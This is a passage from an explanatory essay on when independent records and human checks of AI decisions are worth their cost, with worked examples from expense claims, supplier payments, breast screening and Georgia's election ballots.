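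The group must also stay independent. If doctors learn which patients the score tends to flag and apply this knowledge to the group, the outcomes no longer show what happens without the AI. Assigning separate doctors to the group would help, if a hospital has enough of them.

### A rule for deciding

The following rule is an original synthesis, not a published standard. A record is worth keeping when the expected loss that it would expose, in time for someone to correct it, exceeds the record's cost. The loss avoided in a year is

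decisions checked × share with an error × chance that the check finds the error × share of the loss still correctable × average loss per error

Only errors that no other control would catch should count towards the benefit of an independent record. The cost includes making, keeping and checking the record, any loss from working without the AI, and an allowance for harm to privacy.

One hypothetical company uses an AI to process small expense claims, and an employee could check each claim against the card issuer's statement. Another uses an AI to prepare large payments, and an employee could phone each supplier to confirm the bank account before the money leaves. The card issuer's and suppliers' records already exist outside the AI's control, so the only cost counted here is the cost of checking them.

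| Assumption | Small expense claims | Large payments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year, all checked | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Share with an error | 1% | 0.05% |
| Average loss per error | $5 | $500,000 |
| Chance that the check finds the error | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the loss still correctable | 80% | 100% |
| **Loss avoided a year** | **$36,000** | **$45,000** |
| Cost per check | $0.50 | $50 |
| **Cost a year** | **$500,000** | **$10,000** |

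Checking every expense claim by hand would cost nearly 14 times as much as it saves, while phoning the suppliers is a good investment.

Checking the expense claims becomes worthwhile if each check costs less than 3.6 cents. If a program compares the AI's entries with the card issuer's digital statement for 1 cent each, checking costs $10,000 a year.

The phone calls are worth their cost if the employee makes them before the company sends the payments, but may not be if the employee makes them afterwards. If the company can recover only 10% of the money by then, the calls save $4,500 a year and cost $10,000.

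The least certain number is the error rate. The second company expects one misdirected payment every ten years, so it cannot tell from its own experience whether the true rate is half or twice that. The calls are worthwhile if at least one payment in 9,000 would go astray without them. A company that could not survive losing $500,000 should probably phone even if errors are rarer, because this threshold is based on average losses over many years and a single error could bankrupt the company.

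### Does cheap AI make human checks too expensive?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while verification gets more expensive, because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. Some checks then cost more than they are worth, even though they are technically possible. Businesses deploy the AI anyway, and hidden risks build up.

This is a plausible forecast of what businesses will do, but cheap AI does not by itself make checking a bad investment. If an AI prepares a payment for 1 cent, a $50 phone call to verify it costs 5,000 times as much. The call is still worthwhile because a misdirected payment loses $500,000.

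The incentives are a bigger problem. If customers bore 90% of that loss, the calls would cost the company $10,000 and save it only $4,500, so it would skip them even though they prevent $45,000 of harm. This is a good reason for a regulator to require a record that a company would not choose to keep.

The best figures supporting the objection come from breast screening. In a simulation by Hill and Roadevin, replacing both human readers with AI saved about £160 per woman over her lifetime, while replacing one saved £31. Keeping one human reader alongside the AI therefore cost about £128 more per woman than using AI alone, but led to 29 fewer cancer deaths per 100,000 women, at roughly £440,000 for each death avoided. By the health service's usual standard for value, AI alone was the best choice.

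That result probably depends heavily on the £25.11 price of a human reading. The simulation also takes the AI's relative accuracy from a Swedish trial, so it leaves out the benefit of a human reader noticing if a later version of the AI gets worse.

Random checks can provide much of that protection for less. The UK performed 1.95 million screening mammograms in 2023–24. Even at £25.11 per reading, having a person read a random 5% of them would cost about £2.4 million, compared with £49 million for all of them. The saving grows with volume, because the sample size needed to measure an error rate hardly depends on the number of decisions. If cheap AI leads an organization to make ten times as many decisions, the sampling cost per decision falls by about 90%.

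Checking a sample can pay for itself even when it finds few errors. If the first company checks 250 expense claims a month by hand, it spends $1,500 a year and recovers only about $108 from those claims. But suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a software update raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, and that without the sample nobody would notice for six months. The extra errors would cost $225,000 over that time. If the company uses the sample to find the fault after one month, it avoids $187,500 of those losses. Given the 5% chance, the sample would save about $9,400 a year on average.

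Sampling would not work for the large payments, because phoning 10 of the 200 suppliers would miss 95% of the misdirected payments.

### Using records that already exist

Georgia's experience shows how much an organization can save by reusing a record. According to Georgia Recorder (2026), the secretary of state estimated in 2025 that new equipment to count votes from readable text instead of QR codes would cost roughly $66 million, including 33,000 ballot printers. But the existing ballots include that text. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia election officials have no idea how to run elections after July* (2026) reports that separate software could read it for about $300,000 per election, so $66 million would cover 220 elections.

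A state senator questioned whether Georgia could legally use the cheaper plan's software without federal certification. Like a hand count, the plan would also miss any misprints by the touchscreens. In 2011, NIST's working group found no design that was likely to rule out undetectable errors in recording votes without needing paper records.

For payments and expense claims, banks and card issuers already keep an independent record for their own purposes, so a company pays only for access and comparison. To check an AI's advice, the company usually has to pay an expert to work through a sample of the same cases.
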